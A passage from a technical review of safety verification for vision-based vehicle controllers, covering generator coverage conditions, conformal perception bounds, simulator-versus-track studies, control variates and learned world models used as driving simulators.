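Ma, Wu and colleagues supply the missing margin in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. Let $h(s,\omega)$ be the image that the real camera delivers in state $s$, where $\omega$ stands for everything else that affects it, such as the light and the texture of the road. The condition is:

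$$\sup_{s,\,\omega}\ \inf_{z}\ \lVert h(s,\omega) - g(s,z)\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

For every combination of state and surroundings, some latent value must make the generator produce an image within $\varepsilon$ of the real one. The generator need not match how often images occur in the world, and it may also produce unrealistic ones. The condition therefore requires complete recall at distance $\varepsilon$ but not precision.

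If the condition holds, a proof about generated images transfers to the real camera, provided that the proof also covers every image within $\varepsilon$ of a generated one. Let $f$ be the controller and let $F$ give the next state from the current state and the controller's action. $S_t$ is the set of states the real system can be in after $t$ steps, and $\hat S_t$ is the corresponding set in the proof. The argument goes step by step:

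1. Both sets begin with the same starting state, so $S_0 = \hat S_0$.
2. Suppose that $S_t$ lies inside $\hat S_t$. Take any real state $s$ in $S_t$ and any image $x = h(s,\omega)$ that the camera might deliver there.
3. By the condition, some $z$ satisfies $\lVert x - g(s,z)\rVert \le \varepsilon$. The proof therefore allowed for $x$ in state $s$.
4. The real next state, $F(s, f(x))$, is then in $\hat S_{t+1}$. This is true for every $s$ and $x$, so $S_{t+1}$ lies inside $\hat S_{t+1}$.

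The same reasoning applies at every step, so the proof's sets contain every state the real system can reach. If all the states in those sets are safe, the real system is safe too. This relies on a separate assumption that $F$ describes the vehicle's motion correctly. A poor generator needs a larger $\varepsilon$ to meet the condition, but the verifier must then consider more images at every step, and the proof may fail.

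### Verifying a sample of starting states

Calculating the reachable states from every possible start takes a great deal of computing. Ma and colleagues instead draw $N$ starting states at random from those that occur in use and run the verifier from each one, over all latent values, for a fixed number of steps. If it proves $V$ of them safe, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, gives a lower bound on the probability that a new start is safe:

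$$\Pr[\text{safe}] \;\ge\; \frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

The bound holds with confidence $1-\delta$. The paper calls the result semi-probabilistic because it is statistical about where the vehicle starts and worst-case about the camera images.

Suppose the verifier proves 980 of 1,000 starts safe and the developer wants 99% confidence. The square root is $\sqrt{\ln(200)/2000} \approx 0.051$, and the bound is $0.98 - 0.051 \approx 0.93$. The developer can then claim that at least 93% of starts are safe, which leaves up to 7% unaccounted for. Part of that 7% arises because the formula is loose when failures are rare. The Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact calculation for counts of successes and failures, gives about 0.967 from the same numbers.

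Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts and 95% confidence in their experiments, so their formula could give at most about 0.97, even if every start had passed.

They tested the method on a taxiing aircraft in X-Plane, a car in the driving simulator CARLA, a simulated drone and a physical racing car. They also trained the controllers to be easier to verify, by penalising rapid growth in the range of reachable states and returning more often to starting states that were hard to prove safe. In all four settings, the lower bounds were higher than those of three existing methods for training safe controllers, and the controllers controlled the vehicles about as well as before. In X-Plane, a GAN led to better bounds and better driving than a diffusion model did.

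The physical car is a one-tenth-scale racer that follows lanes in a miniature city. The researchers photographed 400 views from the car, labelled each by hand with the car's position and heading, and used them to adjust the generator they had trained on CARLA. Their method gave a higher lower bound on the probability of staying in lane for this car too. The images were only 8 by 16 grey pixels, but the experiment tests the method outside the simulator, on photographs from the camera that the generator has to imitate.

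Whether the bound applies to the physical car depends on the condition on $\varepsilon$. A March 2025 preprint stated this condition without testing it, and the conference version adds a test. For each image in a separate test set, the researchers searched for the latent values that gave the smallest mean squared error (the squared difference in brightness, averaged over the pixels). They repeated this for generators with 2 to 64 latent variables. In all four settings, the average error fell rapidly as the number of latent variables rose. The search could miss the best latent values, so the true errors may be smaller than reported.

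However, the condition limits the largest error, while the researchers report the average. If 999 test images have an error of 0.001 and one has an error of 0.5, the average is 0.0015, and that one image might show the only pedestrian in the set. The test is good evidence that the generators imitate ordinary views well, but it doesn't show whether any useful $\varepsilon$ covers every view.

### Why no sample can establish "every image"

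Reporting the largest error instead of the average would be an improvement, but it would still only limit how often the generator could be missing images. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 independent images not used in training, and finds a generated image within $\varepsilon$ of every one. If the generator misses a fraction $p$ of the images that occur in service, the chance of seeing no miss in the sample is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0003, so at 95% confidence the developer can rule out a miss rate above 3 in 10,000, but not a lower one. At 20 frames a second, that rate would mean a miss about every three minutes.

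The same calculation gives the following limits for other sample sizes:

| Independent images, all within $\varepsilon$ | Miss rate that remains possible | Time between misses at 20 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% | 7 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 minutes |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 4.6 hours |
| 216 million | 0.0000014% | 1,000 hours |

The 400 photographs of the miniature city would belong in the top row if the researchers had kept them all for testing, but they needed them for training. Video fills the lower rows more slowly than its frame count suggests, because consecutive frames are almost identical. An hour of driving yields 72,000 frames but far fewer independent images, all from the same hour's weather.

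A miss means that the controller has received an image the proof does not cover. The controller may well handle that image correctly, but the theorem requires a miss rate of exactly zero. A finite sample cannot establish this on its own, because it could contain no misses even if the true rate were above zero. Extending the result to every image takes an assumption about the images that were not sampled. For example, if a developer knew how fast the view can change as the vehicle moves, a dense enough grid of positions would limit the error between them. No comparable grid exists for dirt, shadows and worn paint, because nobody has a complete list of the ways they vary.

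Developers can therefore try to justify the condition from physics, as the exact geometric models do for flat signs, or accept a claim that holds only with some probability.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. It requires no knowledge of how the errors are distributed or how the neural network works. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the method's use in autonomous systems.

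Take 99 measured errors and sort them from smallest to largest. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 possible places in the order. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest is therefore at least 95%. In general, with $K$ past errors and an acceptable failure probability $\delta$, the limit is the error at position

$$\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

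in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. If this position is greater than $K$, the method gives no finite limit, so a developer needs at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ past errors. That is 19 for a 95% guarantee and 999,999 for a failure probability of one in a million.

The 95% is an average over all the sets of past errors that the developer might have collected, so the true probability for a particular set can be higher or lower. With 99 errors, it typically lies within about two percentage points of 95%, and with 999, within about 0.7 points. A developer who wants confidence in their particular set can choose a larger error from the list. With 1,000 errors, Lindemann and colleagues' simplest correction for 99% confidence, which also comes from Hoeffding's inequality, adds $\sqrt{\ln(100)/2000} \approx 0.048$ to the required share, so the developer would take the error that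 99.8% of the list falls below.

A developer could apply the method to a generator, using the distances $d_i$ for fresh images as the errors. The next image's distance would then be at most $\varepsilon$ with 95% probability. For a vehicle that receives 20 images a second, this is close to useless, since a 5% miss rate allows one miss a second. A better choice is to treat a whole drive as one item and use its largest error. The 95% guarantee then covers every frame of the next drive at once, and holds even though neighbouring frames resemble each other.

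### Bounding perception errors without generating images

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, use this idea to do without a generator. They object that for learned models of the environment, "real-world validity" remains in question, and that verifiers struggle with individual pixels. Their proof uses only the perception network's estimate of the state:

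$$\hat s_k = s_k + v_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the true state at step $k$, $\hat s_k$ is the estimate and $v_k$ is the error. If the developer can bound $v_k$, the reachability calculation needs no images. This bound resembles the one on perception errors in CAMUS, but it comes from recorded errors rather than a proof. Both require perception to be separate from control.

A single limit for all situations would have to be as large as the worst error anywhere. Camera images may blur at high speed, for instance, and the network may be accurate the rest of the time. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into regions and calculate a limit for each:

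1. Record many complete runs, with the true state and the network's estimate at every step.
2. For each run, find the largest error that occurred while the system was in a given region.
3. Apply conformal prediction to these largest errors to get a limit $\eta_i$ for region $i$, with failure probability $\alpha_i$.
4. Calculate the reachable states, allowing any error up to $\eta_i$ whenever the system is in region $i$.

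The probability that at least one limit fails during a run is no more than the sum of the $\alpha_i$. If the sum is 5%, the real system has at least a 95% probability of staying within the calculated states for the whole run. Dividing that 5% equally among five regions leaves 1% for each, and a 1% failure probability requires at least 99 recorded runs. Using more regions fits the errors more closely but requires more data.

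A search program sets the boundaries of the regions. It favours small limits in states that the system visits often and early in a run, because early errors grow as the calculation proceeds. A follow-up paper, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), also uses the program to set how much of the 5% each region receives.

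They tested the method on two simulated tasks, with 4,000 runs for each. In one, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and a network estimates its position from a camera image. The other is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using 21 laser distance measurements instead of a camera. The comparison method sets a separate error limit for each time step, whatever the state. These are the results with the smallest reachable sets for each method:

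| | Hill car, limits by time | Hill car, limits by state | Racing car, limits by time | Racing car, limits by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of the reachable sets | 5.508 | 4.360 | 2.469 m² | 2.456 m² |
| Test runs that stayed within the error limits | 94.2% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Proven distance from the wall | – | – | 19.8 cm | 21.0 cm |
| Computing time | 48 hours | 256 hours | 196 hours | 213 hours |

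For the hill car, limits by state reduced the total size by 21% but took five times as much computing, because a reachable set that crosses a boundary between regions must be followed separately on each side. For the racing car, the area was almost the same and the proven clearance grew by about a centimetre. The advantage also depends on how well the comparison method is tuned. Waite and colleagues first reported that the widest reachable set for the hill car was 0.115 with their method and 0.225 with limits by time. When the follow-up gave the time-based method 200 tuning runs instead of 100, its figure fell to 0.177.

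The racing runs last five seconds. A 95% guarantee allows up to one run in twenty to leave the calculated states, which is far too many for a car on a public road. The method can give stronger guarantees, but they require correspondingly more runs, and each run must include the true state at every step, which is easy to record in a simulator but hard to measure outdoors. A failed proof is also harder to diagnose with this method, because the developer has no generated picture of the runway or road to inspect.

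### When the next run is different

Conformal prediction assumes that the recorded runs and the next run are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of any outcome. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this assumption, but it fails if the developer recorded all the earlier runs in summer and the next one takes place in snow.

Changing the controller can also violate the assumption, because a new controller steers the vehicle into different states, where the perception network may make larger errors. Waite and colleagues record all their runs with the controller they want to verify, and leave using data from other controllers to future work.

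In the hill-car experiment, the researchers trained the perception network on images with varied contrast and then blurred the images in the recorded runs. They present this as a demonstration that the method can handle conditions absent from the network's training data. It can, but only because the recorded runs used to set the error limits contained the blur. The training data can therefore differ from service conditions, as long as the data used to set the error limits do not.

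Some versions of the method allow for a limited difference between the recorded data and service. If the developer knows that no outcome is more than three percentage points more likely in service than in the recorded data, a limit chosen to hold with 98% probability still holds with 95% probability. If the difference could exceed five points, no finite limit can guarantee 95%. Lindemann and colleagues also describe a version that gives some recorded data more weight. A developer could use it, for example, if rain were four times as common in service as in the recordings, provided that the ratio was known and the errors in rain stayed the same.

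These corrections require a figure for how much the recorded data differ from data in service, and conformal prediction does not provide one. When the runs come from a simulator, that figure has to measure the gap between the simulator and the world. Waite and colleagues leave extending guarantees from simulation to a deployed system to future work.

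## Testing whether simulated results hold in the real world

The most direct way to measure the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulator and the world, is to run the same scenario in both and compare what the vehicle does. Real runs are expensive, so most of these experiments are small. They show that some failures happen only in simulation and others only on the road.

### From the simulator to the test track

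In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) generated 1,294 simulated test cases for a self-driving car. They ran seven of these cases on a test track, for a total of 23 runs.

| Result in the simulator | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 1 (6.7%) | 14 (93.3%) |

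A safety case can tolerate simulated failures that do not happen on the track, although they waste track time and may lead the developer to make the car slower or more cautious than necessary. It is much worse when the system passes in simulation but fails in the real world, because the safety case then contains a false claim. A proof that a system is safe for every permitted configuration consists entirely of simulated passes, so its value depends on how often the system also passes in the real world.

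With one track failure in 15 runs of simulated passes, the true failure rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. Even this figure assumes independent runs, though many repeated the same case. The researchers also selected the seven cases, so the percentages do not describe all 1,294. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of simulated passes fail on the track, a developer would have to test 299 randomly chosen passes there without a failure. Fremont and colleagues say their simulator is not accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car. They use it to find cases worth taking to the track, and 5 out of 8 is a good result for that purpose.

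### Two simulators, two verdicts

If simulators were close to reality, they would also be close to one another. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) with two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In both, they ran PeVi, a system that warns a driver about pedestrians ahead. They kept the scene as plain as they could, with a straight road, no buildings and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point, direction and speed until it had found 400 collisions or near misses in each simulator. The researchers counted a safety violation when PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator.

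| Scenarios found in | Run again in | Violations that recurred | Other scenarios that became violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34%) | 38 of 171 (22%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 212 of 236 (90%) | 0 of 164 |

A developer who used only PreScan would have accepted 38 scenarios that fail in Pro-SiVIC. The experiment did not include a real car, so it does not show which simulator was right.

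Much of the disagreement came from how the car and the pedestrian moved. In 125 of the 400 PreScan scenarios, they no longer came close enough in Pro-SiVIC to count even as a near miss. The pedestrians also looked different. PreScan used a man who swung his arms as he ran, and Pro-SiVIC used a woman who pumped hers like a sprinter. The researchers found only one rule about PeVi's failures that held in both simulators. PeVi missed the pedestrian in every scenario where the car was going 72 km/h or more.

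### Counting only the failures that simulators agree on

Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator, but the results can conflict. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) propose using two general-purpose simulators, which they call "digital siblings", and multiplying the failure probabilities from each. If a car always fails on a certain kind of road in one simulator and never fails there in the other, the combined probability of failure is zero.

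They measured how well the siblings predicted failures in a digital twin, a simulator built to copy one particular vehicle, in this case a one-sixteenth-scale electric car. They tested three lane-keeping networks, each trained in two ways. In four of the six cases, the siblings' combined result correlated better with the twin than either sibling's result did alone. In the most favourable case, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.58 separately and 0.71 combined. In one of the other two cases, the combined result correlated less well than either sibling's alone.

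Biagiola and colleagues call multiplying the simulators' failure probabilities conservative because it reports a failure only when the simulators agree. This reduces false alarms, which suits an engineer with a long list of suspected faults to check. A safety case needs the opposite rule, where a scenario passes only if it passes in every simulator. If two simulators each give an independent 50% chance of failure, multiplying gives 25%, but the chance that at least one shows a failure is 75%. For the scenarios that Borg and colleagues found in PreScan, the stricter rule would accept 133 instead of 171.

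Even the stricter rule cannot reveal a fault that both simulators share. If neither can render worn paint, their results will agree for every road with worn paint, and both may be wrong.

### Small cars on real floors

A digital twin is also a simulator, so its predictions need checking against the physical car. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, had already done this with a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track. They degraded the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths. Three lane-keeping networks each drove one lap per condition on the track and one in the twin, giving 285 pairs of laps.

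The result was equally severe in 58% of the pairs, worse in reality in 27%, and worse in simulation in 15%. Of 86 laps that the simulated car completed without a failure, 25 (29%) ended in a failure on the real track. That rate is much higher than Fremont and colleagues' 1 in 15, but the degraded images were meant to push the networks to their limits.

Deliberate attacks had the opposite effect. The researchers computed patterns to force the car off the track and added them to the camera image. The attacks did more harm in simulation in 16 of 36 configurations and more harm in reality in none. The researchers suggest that natural variation in real images disrupts the patterns. A developer therefore cannot correct a simulator's results with one fixed safety margin, because the direction of the error depends on the kind of test.

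In normal driving, the steering angles had statistically indistinguishable distributions for the simulated twin and the physical car, yet the two cars followed different paths. Comparing only the networks' outputs would have missed this difference. However, Stocco and colleagues trained one copy of each network on simulated images for the twin and another on real images for the physical car, so some of the difference may come from the networks and not from the simulator.

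They also looked for a way to save track time, and found that a network's uncertainty about its steering, measured in simulation, gave some warning of failures on the real track. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the 86 laps that succeeded in simulation would have caught 21 of the 25 track failures, while the other four would have gone into the safety case as passes.

A newer experiment removes the weakness by using the same driving software in every setting. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a small car with a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with light. One of its two driving systems was a neural network that had learned to steer from camera images using 50 laps of real driving. The other found obstacles with the LiDAR and planned a path around them.

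The researchers ran both systems in four ways. At one extreme everything was physical, and at the other everything was simulated. In between, they drove the physical car while feeding its software simulated sensor data, or left the real sensor data in place and inserted simulated obstacles into it. They call this last arrangement mixed reality. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a crash or off the road:

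| System and course | All physical | All simulated | Physical car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| LiDAR, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

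On an easier course, every run succeeded in all four arrangements. On the harder ones, the full simulation both underestimated and overestimated performance, even for the same camera network. That network failed in full simulation on a course the real car completed every time, but succeeded there in a room where the real car left the track every time. The researchers think the simulator's unchanging scenery hid the effect of an unfamiliar background.

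The LiDAR system failed only in reality. When its planner was given the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs on the real course and all eight in simulation. The failures therefore came from errors in detecting the obstacles, which the simulator's clean sensor data had concealed. The simulator also got the car's motion wrong, making left turns about 45% too tight, but this did not cause the failures.

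Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as physical tests on every course. With three to eight runs per course, the true failure rates could still differ considerably, but the LiDAR system also hit obstacles in the same place in both kinds of test. The method requires the physical car and room, so it cannot test the car in a snowstorm or on a road that the developer has no access to. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore provide good evidence for testing with virtual obstacles in real surroundings, but also reason for caution about safety claims based on tests where the surroundings are virtual too.

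### When the simulator runs late

All these comparisons require the simulator to deliver its data on time. Lambertenghi and colleagues checked this over 5,000 samples and found that every arrangement kept up with real time. In Borg and colleagues' tests, PeVi failed to receive about a fifth of Pro-SiVIC's messages, so they ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result.

Timing faults limited what the TIGARS project could show in simulation. *Using simulation*, guidance by Ryan, Fetcher and Imai published by the University of York, describes the project's trial of a golf cart that controlled its speed using stereo cameras, a LiDAR and the object detector YOLO. The simulated LiDAR ran too slowly at full detail, so the team kept only the 15 degrees on either side of straight ahead. They justified this by saying that their test cases did not need the rest, though a test with a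 vehicle approaching from the side would have needed it.

Even then, the set-up processed only about 57 seconds of real-time data in a minute, so a ten-minute test would end about half a minute behind. The timing also varied from run to run, so the team could not repeat a test exactly. This undermines regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after changing the software to check that it still works. If a test fails, the cause may be the new software or a change in when the simulator delivered its images. The team tried to align the data streams by their time stamps, but this did not fully solve the problem.

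The physical tests also had faults. The team ran the cart on rollers indoors and put up panels showing a person or a car. Because the room was small, they scaled down the distances at which the cart should slow or stop, and its vision sensors became erratic at these shorter distances. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a good simulator may sometimes be the better choice. A laboratory test also approximates the road, so a developer who uses one to check a simulator has to justify both the test and the simulator.

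### Putting a bound on the difference

Failure counts don't tell an engineer how far a simulator is wrong, or in which states. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, calculate a simulation-gap function, which bounds the difference between two descriptions of how a system moves. One description, $f$, is a short set of equations that an engineer can use to design a controller. The other, $\hat f$, is a detailed simulator whose inner workings the engineer does not need to know. For every state $x$ and command $u$, each component of the next state must satisfy

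$$|\hat f(x,u) - f(x,u)| \le \gamma(x,u)$$

The engineer finds $\gamma$ in four steps:

1. Choose sample states so that every possible state lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them.
2. From each sample state, apply every permitted command in both the equations and the simulator, and record the difference after one time step.
3. Fit a function, such as a polynomial, that stays as low as possible without falling below any recorded difference.
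4. Add $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ limits how quickly the difference and the fitted function can change from one state to the next.

The last step extends the bound from the samples to the states between them. For a simulated pendulum, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.011 to 0.0022 lowered the largest bound on the error in angular velocity from 0.203 to 0.056. The bound is guaranteed only if $L$ is correct, and $L$ is also estimated from data. If the difference jumps between two samples, for example because a wheel starts to slip, the estimate of $L$ may be too low.

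When designing a controller, the engineer treats the gap as a disturbance. The next state could lie anywhere between $f-\gamma$ and $f+\gamma$, and the design software accepts a command only if every state in that range is safe. In simulator tests, a pendulum controller designed without $\gamma$ left its permitted range, while one designed with $\gamma$ stayed inside but worked from fewer starting states. The same bound could help check an existing controller. In Katz and colleagues' taxiing proof, for example, a gap function could widen each box of possible next states to allow for wind and tyre slip.

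Many simulators include random noise, so the same command does not always lead to the same next state. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, therefore bound the average next state. They run the simulator $N$ times from each sample and use Chebyshev's inequality. It states that the measured average differs from the true one by more than $\delta$ with a probability of at most

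$$\frac{M}{\delta^2 N}$$

where $M$ is an upper limit on the variance.

The test used a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. With a controller based on the 2024 method, 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point ended in a collision. With the new bound and 1,000 repetitions for each sample and command, none did. The reported guarantee that the average path meets the requirement is 95.95%.

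The collision counts are more convincing than the guarantee. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the error for one state and command at a time. The controller needs the bound to hold for all of them at once, but the proof does not add up the probabilities that it fails. The published numbers also do not fit the formula. For the robot's first coordinate, a variance limit of 0.007, a $\delta$ of 0.01 and 1,000 runs give a failure probability of 7%, but the paper reports 0.28%. The 1,000 runs without a collision support the simpler claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of simulated runs from that starting point would end in one.

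In both papers, the gap is between a set of equations and a simulator, which Sangeerth and colleagues assume is close to reality. They leave measuring the gap with real data to future work. That would be slow, because a physical TurtleBot would have to try each of its 441 possible commands 1,000 times from every sample state.

### Correcting many simulated tests with a few real ones

An inaccurate simulator can still be useful, as long as its errors are consistent. In *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features*, Saraswat, Vishe and Singh (2026) compared a calibrated vehicle simulator with proving-ground data for driver-assistance functions, measuring how quickly the brakes responded, the distance to other vehicles, sideways drift, and when the system activated. They found virtual and physical tests largely interchangeable in a number of scenarios,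 and they propose a correlation threshold as part of a route to replacing physical tests.

Correlation alone would be a poor criterion for replacing a physical test with a simulated one. Suppose a car stops 2, 3 and 4 metres from an obstacle in three simulated tests, and 0, 1 and 2 metres from it in the real ones. The correlation is perfect, but the real car touched the obstacle in a test where the simulated car stopped 2 metres away. A developer who wants to drop the physical test also needs a limit on the size of the simulation's error.

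High correlation is enough if the developer keeps some physical tests and uses them to correct the simulated ones. Statisticians call the technique control variates. The developer runs $n$ scenarios both on the road and in the simulator, then runs $k$ more in the simulator only. The corrected estimate of the real average is

$$\hat\mu = \bar F_n - \beta\,(\bar G_n - \bar G_k)$$

Here $\bar F_n$ is the average real result, $\bar G_n$ is the average simulated result for the same scenarios, and $\bar G_k$ is the average simulated result for the extra scenarios. The number $\beta$ determines how strongly the simulator influences the estimate.

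Suppose a car stops 2.1 metres from the obstacle on average in 100 real tests. In simulation, the same 100 scenarios average 2.4 metres and 10,000 others average 2.0 metres. The 100 scenarios were evidently easier than usual, so the real average is probably too favourable. With a $\beta$ of 0.8, the corrected estimate is $2.1 - 0.8 \times 0.4 = 1.78$ metres. If the simulator always stops the car a metre too early, the error appears in both simulated averages and cancels out.

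How much the simulator helps depends on $\rho$, the correlation between real and simulated results for the same scenario. With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{k}{n+k}\right)$$

where $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of the real results. If simulated tests are practically free, $k$ can be very large, and 100 real tests are then worth as much as the following number without a simulator:

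| Correlation between real and simulated results | Equivalent number of real tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.75 | 229 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 5,025 |

If the correlation is zero, the best $\beta$ is also zero, and simulated tests add nothing, however many are run. In practice the developer has to estimate $\beta$ from the paired tests, so with few pairs a poor simulator can make the real-world estimate slightly worse.

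*Sim2Val* (2025) applies control variates to road tests of a car driven by a single neural network. It takes events such as intersections, bends and stops from the recordings, replays the first two seconds of each, and simulates the next eight with the network in control. It then compares the real and simulated drives on measures such as how well the car kept to the middle of its lane and how far it was from the nearest road user. The results correlated so well that training an extra function to improve the match brought no further benefit. The paper also tests the method on nuPlan, a driving benchmark. For scenes at intersections, the squared correlation between an overall driving score and the four measures used to predict it was 0.568. By the formula above, each test would be worth up to 2.3 tests without control variates.

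The paired scenarios have to be drawn at random from the same mix as the simulated ones. Fremont and colleagues chose their seven cases based on what had happened in the simulator, so those cases would not qualify. The result is also an average, so it cannot support a claim about every configuration.

Crashes are harder to estimate this way than lane-keeping. If none of 100 real tests ends in a crash, the real results are all identical, so the data contain no correlation from which to calculate $\beta$. The corrected crash rate is then zero however many crashes the simulator produced, although 100 runs without a crash are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost 3%.

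## Learned world models as simulators

Checking a simulator against the road requires a real drive to compare with each simulated one. World models can generate drives that nobody has recorded, so the matching real drive often doesn't exist. Several companies still test their driving systems in these models, and researchers have begun to set out what a developer should show before the results count as safety evidence.

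### How a drive runs inside a world model

A test begins with a few camera frames, either real or generated. From these frames, the driving system chooses an action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The world model takes the frames and the action and generates the next frame, which goes back to the driving system:

$$a_t = \pi(o_{\le t}), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim p(o' \mid o_{\le t},\, a_t)$$

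Here $o_{\le t}$ stands for all the frames up to time $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $\pi$ is the driving system and $p$ is the world model. The model samples each frame at random, with likelier frames drawn more often, so the same test can turn out differently when run twice. At ten frames a second, a 20-second drive takes 200 rounds. After the first few, the model works entirely from frames it generated, so small errors can build up. Waymo notes that longer simulations are harder to keep stable.

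Replaying a recording avoids this problem but can't show the consequences of a new action. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares it to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but ignores the car under test. If that car brakes earlier than the recorded one, the vehicle behind it keeps going and may drive through it. In a closed-loop simulation, the vehicle behind should brake too.

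### What Waymo and Wayve publish

Waymo's world model, introduced in February 2026, is adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. It generates lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control it with driving actions, a layout of roads and traffic, or text. For example, they can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and test whether it could safely have gone first.

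Waymo uses simulation to help decide whether to release new software. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a program called the Critic, which looks for poor driving in the fleet's records. Waymo generates better responses to those situations and trains its driving software on them. It then tests the software in the simulator, where the Critic checks the fixes. Waymo deploys the software only once it has used its safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk".

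In Waymo's account, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one foundation model. Waymo presents this as a strength, but it could also cause all three to share the same error. If the foundation model has never learned what a fallen cyclist looks like, the simulator may not generate one, the driving software may not recognise one, and the Critic may not detect the mistake. Genie 3 was trained on a much wider range of videos, which may reduce this risk for the simulator. Waymo also runs a separate safety system in the car that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

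Waymo's introduction of the world model shows many example videos but no measured comparison with real drives. Researchers at Waymo and Google DeepMind did publish such a comparison for another model, which generates clips of 17 frames at 128 by 128 pixels. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Drive&Gen*, tested whether a planner, the software that chooses the car's path, reacts in the same way to a real clip and to a generated clip of the same scene:

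1. The planner proposes ten paths for the real clip and ten for the generated one.
2. A program measures the distance between the two sets of paths.
3. It shuffles the 20 paths into two random groups 1,000 times and measures the distance each time.
4. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a larger distance than the original grouping, the generated clip fails.

They compared this test with the Fréchet video distance (FVD), a common score for how closely generated videos resemble real ones:

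| Generated clips | FVD (lower is better) | Clips that passed the planner test |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as the real clips | 39.9 | 69.6% |
| Same, but without the positions of other road users | 39.0 | 55.3% |
| Changed to rain | 151.3 | 69.3% |
| Changed to night | 493.4 | 67.7% |

When the researchers withheld the positions of other road users, the model put cars in the wrong places, yet the FVD improved slightly. The planner test detected the problem, but even under the best conditions about 30% of the clips failed, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Each clip lasts only 1.7 seconds and follows the path that the real car took, so the test doesn't show how well the model responds to new actions.

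Wayve, a British developer of driving software, has published less about validation. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a world model that generates video from several cameras at once, given the car's motion, the other road users, the surroundings and the type of road. According to the trade publication ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve claims that simulated tests with the model's successor, GAIA-3, closely mirror real driving and that five times fewer synthetic tests have to be rejected. Without the original rejection rate, readers can't tell whether the second claim means a fall from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%. It also covers only tests that somebody recognised as faulty, so it doesn't establish that the accepted ones are correct. TTNews reports that Tesla has said it built a similar simulator.

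### Using one unverified system to test another

Safety engineers have traditionally used a trusted simulator to test a driving system they don't yet trust. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that world models reverse this relationship, because the simulator's own reliability is now in doubt. Engineers can check a conventional simulator part by part, for example by comparing its tyre model with measured braking distances and its lidar model with readings from a wall at a known distance. A world model has no separate tyre model to test, because what it has learned about tyres is spread through the same network that generates the rain.

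Developers can measure the world model's sim-to-real gap wherever they have a recording, as in the planner test, so Oefinger and colleagues go too far in calling it "immeasurable". Developers can't measure the gap directly for unrecorded drives, which are the main reason to use a world model. Oefinger and colleagues also give engineered simulators too much credit, since the two that Borg and colleagues compared often disagreed about the same scenario.

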